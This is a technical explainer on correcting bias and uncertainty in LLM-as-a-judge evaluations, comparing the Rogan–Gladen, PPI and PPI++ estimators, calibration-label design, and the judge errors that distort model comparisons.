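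variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

The first term reflects random variation in which outputs the judge graded. The second comes from estimating specificity, and it has the factor (1 − θ)² because specificity matters only for the share of answers that are wrong. The third comes from estimating sensitivity, and it has the factor θ² because sensitivity matters only for the share that are correct. The variance is divided by *J*² because reversing the judge's compression of the scale magnifies the noise along with the signal.

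| Estimate | Standard error | Multiplied by | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 1,000 outputs | 0.015 | 1.67 | 0.025 |
| Specificity, from 100 labels | 0.046 | 0.67 | 0.031 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 labels | 0.030 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| Corrected score | | | 0.050 |

The contributions combine as the root of the sum of their squares, so the 95% interval is 0.60 ± 0.10. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 200 calibration labels. An evaluator who treated 0.9 and 0.7 as exact would report ±0.05, which is half as wide as it should be. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns against this shortcut when there are few trusted labels. Running the judge on more outputs doesn't help much, because the interval would still be ±0.08 with an unlimited number.

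The simple formula is unreliable in small samples. If a judge passes 20 out of 20 correct responses, the estimated variance of its sensitivity is zero, even though 20 responses are too few to establish its sensitivity exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval from veterinary statistics, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration class, so 20 out of 20 becomes 21 out of 22. It also adds about two of each to the test set. In the running example, the adjustment barely changes the interval, which runs from 0.50 to 0.70.

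Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 values of the true rate, with 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration labels. The adjusted interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of runs at every value. The naive interval almost never did, except at a few values near the point where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

A corrected score can be less accurate than the raw one even when its interval has the right coverage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recalls a 2003 warning from epidemiology that correction can increase the mean squared error. If the model's true rate were 0.70 instead of 0.60, the judge's raw score would average 0.72, with a typical error of about 0.025, including bias. The corrected score would not have this bias, but its typical error would be 0.048. However, the evaluator can't know that the raw score is this close to the truth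 without first measuring the judge's error rates.

Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in real data. They ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The raw scores gave exactly the same order as the human votes in 86 of 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores did so in only 46. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected scores matched the human order in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61. For two weaker judges, the correction helped even with the smaller set of labels.

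### Which responses to label

The second and third terms of the variance are rarely equal, so an even split of the labels can waste some. Lee and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The evaluator first labels a small pilot set, say ten responses of each kind, and estimates the judge's two error rates. The remaining labels then follow the rule

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1) × √κ

where κ is the judge's error rate on incorrect responses divided by its error rate on correct ones. Both factors make sense. A low raw score suggests that most answers are wrong, so specificity matters more, and a class on which the judge often errs needs more labels to pin down its rate.

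Suppose the judge grades a weaker model with a true rate of 0.20 and gives it a raw score of 0.42. In the pilot, the judge correctly grades 7 of 10 incorrect responses and 9 of 10 correct ones. After the small-sample adjustment, κ is 2, and the rule splits a budget of 200 labels into 132 incorrect and 68 correct responses. This narrows the interval to ±0.118, from ±0.132 with an even split. The split that minimizes the variance formula is 172 and 28, which gives ±0.111. The rule misses this minimum because it assumes a nearly perfect judge, whose raw score can stand in for the true rate. For the original model, which has a raw score of 0.66, the rule uses the same pilot to choose 84 and 116, which is very slightly worse than an even split.

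An evaluator doesn't know which class a response belongs to until someone has labelled it. If a model is right 20% of the time, finding 68 correct answers takes about 340 labels. The method is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator already has labelled responses.

The evaluator has to choose which responses to label without regard to the judge's verdicts, or else weight the passed and failed responses back to their real proportions. Without that weighting, labelling 100 passes and 100 fails to find both correct and incorrect responses biases the estimate. In the running example, about 82 of the 100 passes and about 18 of the 100 fails would be truly correct. The judge would appear to have a sensitivity and a specificity of about 0.82 each, and the "corrected" score would be 0.75.

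### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator who can collect 200 human labels could more simply use them on 200 random outputs of the model and report the share that are correct. If the true rate is 0.60, this gives an interval of ±0.07. Combining the same number of labels with 1,000 judge verdicts gives a wider interval of ±0.10, and it would still be wider than ±0.07 with unlimited verdicts.

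Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge is worth having. With unlimited outputs and a large random calibration set, the corrected score has the lower variance if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ [ (1 − θ) × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) + θ × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ] / *J*²

The left side is the variance of a single human label, and the right side is the variance the judge's errors add per label. In the running example they are 0.24 and 0.38, so the human labels give a more precise estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the judge to be more precise, and just above that threshold it is more precise only when the true rate is very close to one half. With both at 0.9, the judge is more precise for true rates between about 0.17 and 0.83. Near 0 or 1, human labels hardly vary, so the judge has little variance to reduce.

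None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences. So whether a judge is worth using depends on the task as well as the judge's strength.

That comparison understates how useful judges can be, because the Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the calibration labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the calibration set is a random sample of the model's own outputs, its labels are also direct evidence of the model's accuracy, which the estimator ignores.

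### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels, which are the direct evidence, and uses the judge's scores to check whether the labelled outputs happen to be easier or harder than the rest.

Suppose people label 200 random outputs and find 57% correct. The judge passes 64% of those 200, but 66% of the other 1,000 outputs. The labelled outputs were evidently slightly worse than the rest, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) raises the estimate to 57% + (66% − 64%) = 59%. The judge's leniency raises both of its pass rates and cancels out in the subtraction, so there is no need to estimate its sensitivity or specificity.

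The judge's averages have sampling error of their own, however, and adding the whole difference may add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the difference a weight λ:

estimate = human mean on the labelled outputs + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled outputs − judge's mean on the labelled outputs)

With random labelling, the average difference between the judge's two means is zero, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the weight with the lowest variance, which can be written as

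λ = *n*/(*n* + *m*) × θ(1 − θ) × *J* / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *m* is the number of labelled outputs. In practice the evaluator estimates it from the data. A good judge gets a weight close to one when there are many unlabelled outputs, and a useless judge gets zero, in which case only the human labels count.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator turns out to belong to the same family. Fiedler shows that when the evaluator computes everything from one calibration set, it is identical to the formula above with a weight of 1/*J*. This makes the methods easy to compare. Here are the intervals for the running example, with 200 randomly chosen labelled outputs and 1,000 unlabelled ones:

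| Method | Weight on the judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ | 0.53 | ±0.056 |
| PPI | 1 | ±0.065 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±0.099 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for yes/no labels and large samples. PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any regular estimator can reach, PPI comes next, and Rogan–Gladen is worst unless the judge is perfect. Their proof uses heavier theory, but the family of weights shows why Rogan–Gladen is worse than PPI. The variance is a parabola in the weight, and the best weight never exceeds one, which is PPI's weight. Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/*J*, is never below one, so going from PPI to Rogan–Gladen always moves away from the minimum.

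In their simulations, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also tried the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with Claude Opus 4 in each pair and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. A tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths from end to end:

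- PPI++: 0.27–0.30
- PPI: 0.35–0.44
- Rogan–Gladen: 0.76–0.96

An interval 0.96 wide excludes almost no possible win rates. The naive intervals were not a usable alternative, because for several combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate. But PPI++ did not achieve much either. The calibration sets held 41 to 49 votes, and those votes alone give a 90% interval about 0.23–0.26 wide by the standard formula. The judges seem to have added no precision on this data.

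Fiedler compares the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The judges saw a model's reasoning with the final letter removed and had to say whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served for calibration. These are the results for one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Subject and judge | *J* | True accuracy | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
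|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 | 0.735 | 0.749 | 0.747 (0.681–0.808) | 0.747 (0.712–0.781) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.718 | 0.826 | 0.577 (0.381–0.700) | 0.665 (0.611–0.715) |
| Law, Mistral Large | 0.18 | 0.308 | 0.698 | 0.216 (0.000–0.503) | 0.359 (0.310–0.408) |

In law, the raw score is more than double the true accuracy. Rogan–Gladen only narrows the accuracy to between zero and one half, while PPI++ relies on the human labels instead, and its estimate is within about five points of the true accuracy. In both biology and law, the PPI++ interval narrowly misses the true accuracy. These figures all come from a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set could explain both misses. The two methods err in the same direction in biology, which is consistent with that explanation.

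### When the share of correct answers changes

PPI++ looks like the better method in every case so far, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often break this condition by collecting labels once and reusing them on later batches, which may contain more or fewer correct answers.

Suppose half of the answers in the calibration set are correct, but 80% are in the new batch. The judge still has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. It passes 60% of the calibration set and 78% of the new batch, a difference of 0.18. The true difference is 0.30, because the judge shrinks every real difference by the factor *J* = 0.6. The methods now give very different answers:

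- Rogan–Gladen: (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.80, which is right.
- PPI: 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68.
- PPI++, if it takes its weight of about 0.52 from the calibration set: 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.18 = 0.59.

The ranking of the methods has reversed because PPI and PPI++ get their precision by relying on the accuracy in the calibration set, which is now the wrong starting point. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated shifts in both directions, with only the Rogan–Gladen estimate staying unbiased. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work. In the version they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, the summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* is more cautious than their theorem, describing PPI-type methods as "often, though not always" more reliable.

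The shift can be deliberate. A calibration set with exactly 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses, like the one at the start of this section, has an accuracy of 0.50 by design. For a model whose true rate is 0.60, PPI with this set would give an estimate of 0.50 + (0.66 − 0.60) = 0.56.

In return, Rogan–Gladen needs the calibration set to be commutable, which it is if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. That is a strong assumption, because the things that make a model fail often make the judge fail too. Difficulty is an obvious example:

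| | Model's accuracy | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hard questions | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If 20% of the calibration questions are easy, the model's accuracy on the calibration set is 0.50 and the judge's overall specificity is 0.61. If 80% of the new batch is easy, accuracy rises to 0.80 and specificity to 0.72. Rogan–Gladen with the calibration set's specificity estimates the new accuracy at 0.76, which is closer than PPI's 0.63 but still four points too low, and more data won't remove that error.

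Lee and colleagues suggest correcting within groups of responses that share the relevant feature, such as length, and then averaging. Here that means estimating the error rates for easy and hard questions separately. The corrected scores are then 0.90 and 0.40, and weighting them by the new mix gives exactly 0.80. The price is that each group needs its own calibration labels, and the evaluator has to think of the right feature in advance. Even identical questions give no guarantee, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* points out, since a change in the style or length of the responses can change the judge's errors. (The same thing happens when the calibration labels come from another model's responses.)

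The choice between the three methods depends mainly on where the labels come from. If they come from a fresh random sample of the model's own outputs, PPI++ is the natural choice because it needs no assumption about the judge. If the labels are older or deliberately balanced, only Rogan–Gladen can give a correct estimate, and it is worth collecting a few dozen fresh labels to test its assumption.

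### How many labels a judge can save

PPI++ makes the best use of a judge when the items to be labelled are chosen at random. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines how much even the best use of a judge can help, and its results are discouraging for evaluating the newest models with older ones.

They measure the benefit as a multiplier on the number of human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, no unbiased estimator can do better than a multiplier of

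1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the running example ρ² is 0.385, so the multiplier is at most 1.63. With only 1,000 unlabelled outputs it is 1.47, which means that the 200 labels do the work of about 294.

Their main theorem shows that when a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the multiplier cannot exceed two. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without such a judge still needs at least 500 with it.

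To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts, so both are 90% accurate. The evaluator is trying to count the model's wrong answers, and the judge makes just as many mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 correct ones. Half of its 200 fails are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 correct ones, the multiplier drops to about 1.25. If all its mistakes are missed wrong answers, it passes everything and is useless, despite agreeing with the truth 90% of the time. High agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a judge saves labels.

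The theorem has conditions, and each of them is a possible way out:

- The judge must be no better at judging than the model is at the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reach a multiplier of four. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the evaluator is testing a weak model.
- The verdicts are yes or no. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI with graded verdicts, after recalibrating them. In their tests, graded verdicts helped in every case but still stayed below two for the strongest models.
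- The labels are a simple random sample. Sampling within groups may do somewhat better, although their experiments rarely found a multiplier above two for leading models with that method either.
- The estimator is unbiased. An evaluator who accepts a little bias is outside the theorem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a route of this kind, fitting the true rate and the judge's error rates together while limiting how bad the judge may be.

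In practice, the multiplier usually seems to fall below this limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated its best possible value for yes/no verdicts on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot responses. That value was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

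The theorem is algebra, so it does not depend on those judges, which are now old. Figures from 2026 also give multipliers below two. With the error rates from Chen and colleagues, the formula gives about 1.3 for their best combination, GPT-5.2 comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best case among Fiedler's judges, Gemma 4 31B grading Qwen's maths, gives 1.8, even though the judge is right 87% of the time and Qwen only 74%. A better judge can bring the multiplier above two, but it has to be much better than the model it grades.

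### Graded scores

Many judges give a grade instead of a pass or fail. For these judges, the correction replaces sensitivity and specificity with a confusion matrix, which lists how often the judge assigns each grade for each true grade. The judge's distribution of grades equals this matrix times the true distribution, so multiplying the judge's distribution by the inverse matrix recovers the true distribution. With two grades, this reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

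Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers with six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", a judge that favours the middle grades, and 200 calibration labels. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The judge put 312 in that group on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. The true number of "weak reject" papers was 300, and the correction changed the judge's count from 322 to 280, which is hardly closer. It also raised the standard error for "weak reject" from 3.4 to 11.8.

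Part of this noise comes from the number of error rates to estimate, which is 30 for six grades instead of two for a yes/no judge. The rest comes from the inversion. Consider a judge with three grades that often confuses neighbours:

| Judge's grade | Truly low | Truly middle | Truly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the true shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, the judge reports 33%, 34% and 33%, so the middle group appears one point larger than its neighbours instead of ten. The inverse multiplies that difference by ten to recover the true one, and it multiplies sampling error in the difference by ten too. With 1,000 responses, chance typically moves the judge's middle share by 1.5 points. If the two end shares absorb that change equally, the corrected middle share moves by 15 points.

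Some quantities are affected less. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the high and low shares by only half, so correcting for them only doubles the noise in that gap. An evaluator who needs the average grade rather than the share of each grade can therefore get a usable answer from the same judge. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the number of error rates to estimate by merging rare grades or assuming that the judge confuses only nearby grades.

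With human labels for a random sample of responses, the evaluator can correct the judge's score without an inversion step. Chen and colleagues estimate the average human score for each grade the judge gives, apply those averages to the unlabelled responses, and use the labelled responses to correct the remaining error. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when equal steps in the judge's grades did not correspond to equal steps in the human score. Like PPI, their method relies on the calibration set, so it also goes wrong when the mix of good and bad responses changes.

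## Comparing models scored by the same judge

Evaluators often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. When the same judge grades both, its errors partly cancel out of the difference between their scores, but only if it makes errors at the same rates on both models.

If two models are each right 60% of the time, the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 gives both a score of 0.66, so the comparison is correct. But if the second model's wrong answers are more convincing, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.6, that model scores 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 and looks four points better than the first. Even if the second model were right only 56% of the time, it would score 0.68 and still look better.

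For any two models, the expected difference in scores is

judged difference = *J* × true difference + mismatch

mismatch = θ × (change in *Se*) − (1 − θ) × (change in *Sp*)

where *J* is the judge's Youden's J on the first model and θ is the second model's true rate. Each change is the figure for the second model minus the figure for the first. When the error rates match, the mismatch is zero and the judge only shrinks the true difference. When two models are nearly equal, the first term is close to zero, so the mismatch can decide which model appears better.

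### Why a judge makes more errors on one model

The wrong answers of stronger models may be harder to check. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this with coding agents, which are language models that edit software on their own. Li took the edits that 35 public agents had proposed for the same 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and counted an edit as correct if the software then passed its tests. Li gave three judges (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) the problem and the edit but not the test results.

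All three judges accepted more failed edits from more capable agents, even when compared with other agents' failures on the same problem. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and the acceptance rate for its failed edits averaged 0.82, and that acceptance rate was 21–26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed edits, depending on the agent, and Gemini accepted between 7.5% and 95%. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct edits, but this rate rose less, so J, the difference between the two rates, was lower for more capable agents. Eight agents built on a different framework, OpenHands, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

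The tests may be wrong, and the judges may have been right to accept some of these edits. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the edits and showed it the official fix. It disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed edits that most judges had accepted, but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Faulty tests are therefore unlikely to explain the trend, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has reviewed the edits.

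The cause is less clear. The judges accepted more failures on problems that few other agents had solved, which fits the idea that mistakes on hard problems are hard to spot. On a set of web-browsing tasks, however, they accepted fewer failures on such problems. Li also showed the judges each agent's closing message to test whether confident summaries were misleading them, and found no measurable increase in false acceptance on average.

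A judge's comparison of two models can also depend on a habit that is more common in one of them. Li's study included customer-service conversations from τ-bench, which counts an agent as successful if it leaves the company's database in the right state. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). The company's policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this 7.4 times per successful conversation and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The database check doesn't cover this rule, but GPT-6 Sol was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. It mentioned the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. An evaluator who cares about the rule might agree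 with the judge, so the reversal is partly due to a difference in estimand between the judge and the database check.

Bias from answer length is a long-standing concern, though newer judges seem less affected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that padding answers with harmless text produced a measured bias of 0.547 for a small Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for several MiniMax judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges in its own test. The two tests differ, so evaluators worried about length should pad some answers and check whether their judge's verdicts change.

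### Preference for its own or similar models' text

A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles this by subtracting a trusted rating of each answer from the judge's rating. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often the judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses wrong answers from another model of similar ability.

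Studies with such controls have conflicting results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, so hiding names does little to prevent self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections that models had made on a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. When selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

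These findings may be compatible. A judge could favour its own text because the phrasing is familiar, or because the text contains mistakes the judge would also make. Such a preference would remain if names were removed, but would disappear in a task with no written answers to grade.

Choosing a judge from another company may not remove the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. But the direction of the bias is hard to predict. On the web-browsing tasks, only three of Jiapeng Li's 14 same-family comparisons were significant, and in one of them a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents'.

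### How shared calibration magnifies a mismatch

Labels are expensive, so an evaluator may measure the judge's error rates on one model's outputs and use them to correct both scores. The results of Lee and colleagues justify this only if the judge's error rates are the same on both models. With shared error rates, the corrected difference is just the judged difference divided by *J*. This restores the true difference to its full size, but it divides the mismatch by *J* as well:

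corrected difference = true difference + mismatch / *J*

Suppose the second model's true rate is 0.5 and the judge's specificity is five points lower on it than on the first. The mismatch is 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 points, and the error in the corrected difference depends on *J*:

| *J* on the calibration model | Error after shared correction |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 points |
| 0.6 | 4.2 points |
| 0.3 | 8.3 points |
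| 0.1 | 25 points |

Correction can still be worthwhile when the models are far apart. Suppose *J* is 0.6 and the mismatch is two points. If the true gap is 20 points, the measured gap is 0.6 × 20 + 2 = 14 points, and dividing by *J* corrects it to 23.3, which is closer to the truth. But if the true gap is only two points, the same correction moves the measured gap from 3.2 to 5.3, which is further away. Shared calibration therefore does the most harm when the models are close.

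Fiedler shows that any method of recovering the difference from shared error rates, including a version of PPI++, has to divide by *J*.

### Fiedler's simulations

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differ by five points, scored by a judge whose sensitivity equals its specificity on each model. The simulations compared raw scores, Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration, and both Rogan–Gladen and PPI++ with separate calibration for each model.

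In one set of simulations, *J* was always 0.05 higher on the second model while its overall level varied. The 95% intervals from shared Rogan–Gladen contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate *J*, and less often still at low *J*. In the other set, *J* was 0.3 on the first model, and the gap in *J* between the models grew from 0 to 0.3. At the largest gap, shared Rogan–Gladen had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores. Separate Rogan–Gladen avoided much of the bias, but its estimates could be too noisy to be competitive. Coverage for PPI++ stayed close to 95% throughout.

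This setup is mild in one respect, because equal increases in sensitivity and specificity have opposite effects on the mismatch and cancel completely at a true rate of 0.5. Fiedler's tests on MMLU-Pro show that real judges can do worse.

### A wrong winner in biology

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, set up as in the single-model tests. For shared calibration, Fiedler treated Qwen as the existing model with labels already available and Gemma 3 as a newcomer without any. These are the estimated differences (Gemma 3 minus Qwen) with Mistral as the judge, and 95% intervals in brackets:

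| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, separate | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

The shared and PPI++ rows use the same total number of labels, while separate Rogan–Gladen uses twice as many.

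In biology, the raw scores rank the wrong model higher, and shared calibration more than doubles the error while the interval still excludes zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen is too imprecise to support a conclusion. PPI++ ranks the right model higher but overestimates its lead by a factor of three, and its interval narrowly misses the true difference. With twice as many labels, PPI++ estimates the lead at +0.142, with an interval of +0.090 to +0.195, which misses the true difference by more. The other judge produces the same pattern of estimates, but it relied on the same calibration questions, so an unlucky split could again explain the overestimate.

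The error rates show where the wrong answer comes from. Mistral passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler's discussion stresses how low the judges' specificity is for Gemma 3, but for Mistral that figure is similar for both models (0.348 and 0.395). The large mismatch is in sensitivity. With Gemma 3's true accuracy of 0.766 and Qwen's *J* of 0.382, the formula gives

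[0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047)] / 0.382 ≈ −0.46

so shared calibration should make Gemma 3 look about 46 points worse than it is. Its actual estimate was 0.244, or 52 points too low. Qwen's own estimate was also too low, by 14 points, which hid part of the error in the comparison.

Gemma 4 also passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause is probably in the answers rather than a quirk of one judge. Gemma 3 may often have reached the right letter through thin or faulty reasoning. The judges were told to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, whereas the answer key checks only the letter.

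### A near-tie in maths

On maths, both the raw scores and shared Rogan–Gladen put Qwen clearly ahead of Gemma 3, although the two models are practically tied. The comparison looks much safer here because Mistral's *J* is 0.397 on Gemma 3 and 0.516 on Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.253 to +0.016, includes zero. An evaluator might reasonably conclude that the judge treats the two models alike.

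Mistral overrates Qwen by 8.7 points and Gemma 3 by 3.8, so the errors don't cancel. Fiedler calculates that the six-point differences in both sensitivity and specificity lower Gemma 3's corrected score by about 5.4 points. The true gap between the models is 0.3 points, so this shift matters much more than it would if the gap were 20 points.

Shared Rogan–Gladen is also wrong with the better judge, Gemma 4. *J* is 0.642 on Gemma 3 and 0.671 on the other model, a difference of only −0.030, but the corrected difference between the models is still −0.057, with an interval that excludes zero. Sensitivity is 4.1 points lower on Gemma 3 and specificity is 1.1 points higher. These changes partly offset each other in *J* but add up in the mismatch, which is about −4.9 points after division by *J*.

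An unreliable judge can also produce the correct difference between two models. In law, Mistral's raw scores give a difference of +0.025, close to the true +0.026, even though they more than double the accuracy of both models. This match is luck, because a judge with a *J* of about 0.16 and the same error rates for both models would have shrunk the difference to less than 0.005. In engineering, the same judge turns a true difference of +0.012 into +0.093, and shared calibration raises it to +0.208.

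Jiapeng Li found a similar increase in error across more comparisons. For 20 pairs of successive coding-agent versions and three judges, the raw difference was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Ordinary noise explains some of this increase. In simulations where the judge treated all agents alike, the same correction raised the average error by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the actual comparisons. The correction magnified errors so much because the judges' typical *J* was only 0.19–0.38.

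### Choosing a calibration design

The safest choice is to label a random sample of questions for both models and apply PPI++ to the differences between the models. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the first model's true result from the second's, and does the same with the judge's verdicts. Choosing the questions at random protects the estimate from bias even when the judge favours one model.

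The analysis should pair the two models' answers to each question, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose the models' true rates are 0.60 and 0.65, and their results differ on 25% of questions. With 200 labelled questions, the interval for the difference is ±0.069. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated widens the interval to ±0.095. If the intervals are calculated by resampling, the evaluator should resample whole questions, keeping both models' answers together.

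The judge adds little precision to such comparisons. With 80 labelled problems, Li's average interval for two coding agents was 14.9 points wide from test results alone and 14.2 points with PPI++. The two agents mostly solve the same problems, so few problems provide information about the difference between them. If results again differ on 25% of tasks, Li calculates that an evaluator without a judge needs about 778 labelled pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap on future tasks. With a fairly informative judge, the evaluator still needs 613, which is more than many benchmarks contain.

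Sharing calibration is reasonable when the expected gap is large, *J* is high and the error rates appear to match. Fiedler recommends testing whether the error rates match by reporting the difference in *J* with a confidence interval. This is a useful warning sign, but it misses the simplest kind of favouritism, where a judge is more lenient towards one model and passes more of both its correct and its wrong answers. If sensitivity is five points higher for that model and specificity is five points lower, *J* is the same for both models, but the five-point mismatch puts the corrected difference off by 8.3 points at a *J* of 0.6.

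It is therefore better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This would have caught the problem in maths with Mistral, where the interval for the difference in sensitivity was entirely below zero (−0.099 to −0.021). The evaluator can also put the ends of such intervals into the mismatch formula to see how large the bias could be. With 100 wrong answers from each model and a specificity of 0.7 on both, the interval for the difference in specificity is about ±0.13. At a true rate of 0.6 and a *J* of 0.6, that alone allows a bias of more than eight points in either direction, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that sharing is safe.

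These tests need labels for both models' outputs, and PPI++ can use those labels directly if they come from a random sample. Shared calibration therefore reduces labeling mainly in later comparisons, when the evaluator reuses error rates already shown to be stable. Li's results are a reason for caution even then, because a new model version can change those rates.

If *J* is low or the error rates clearly differ, the evaluator should make a weaker claim, such as "the comparison is inconclusive", instead of picking the method with the most convincing result. This holds even when the judges produce good overall rankings. Li's judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71–0.79, but in eight of the 60 version comparisons their scores showed a significant improvement that the test results did not establish. In one of these, the success rate fell by 0.4 points while two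 judges' scores showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points.

Even good diagnostics describe only the labelled answers, so they cannot show that the judge will make the same errors on later questions or on outputs from a changed system. They also assume the labels are correct. If the labels underrate one model's style, the judge will appear to favour that model, and a larger calibration set won't reveal the mistake.

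### When the judge changes

Comparisons over time add another problem, because companies replace the models used as judges. If an older judge scored last year's model, the difference between its score and the new model's reflects changes in both the model and the judge. The simplest remedy is to keep the old model's outputs and grade both models with the new judge. An evaluator with a labelled calibration set can also run the new judge on that set to calculate the judge's error rates without new human labels.

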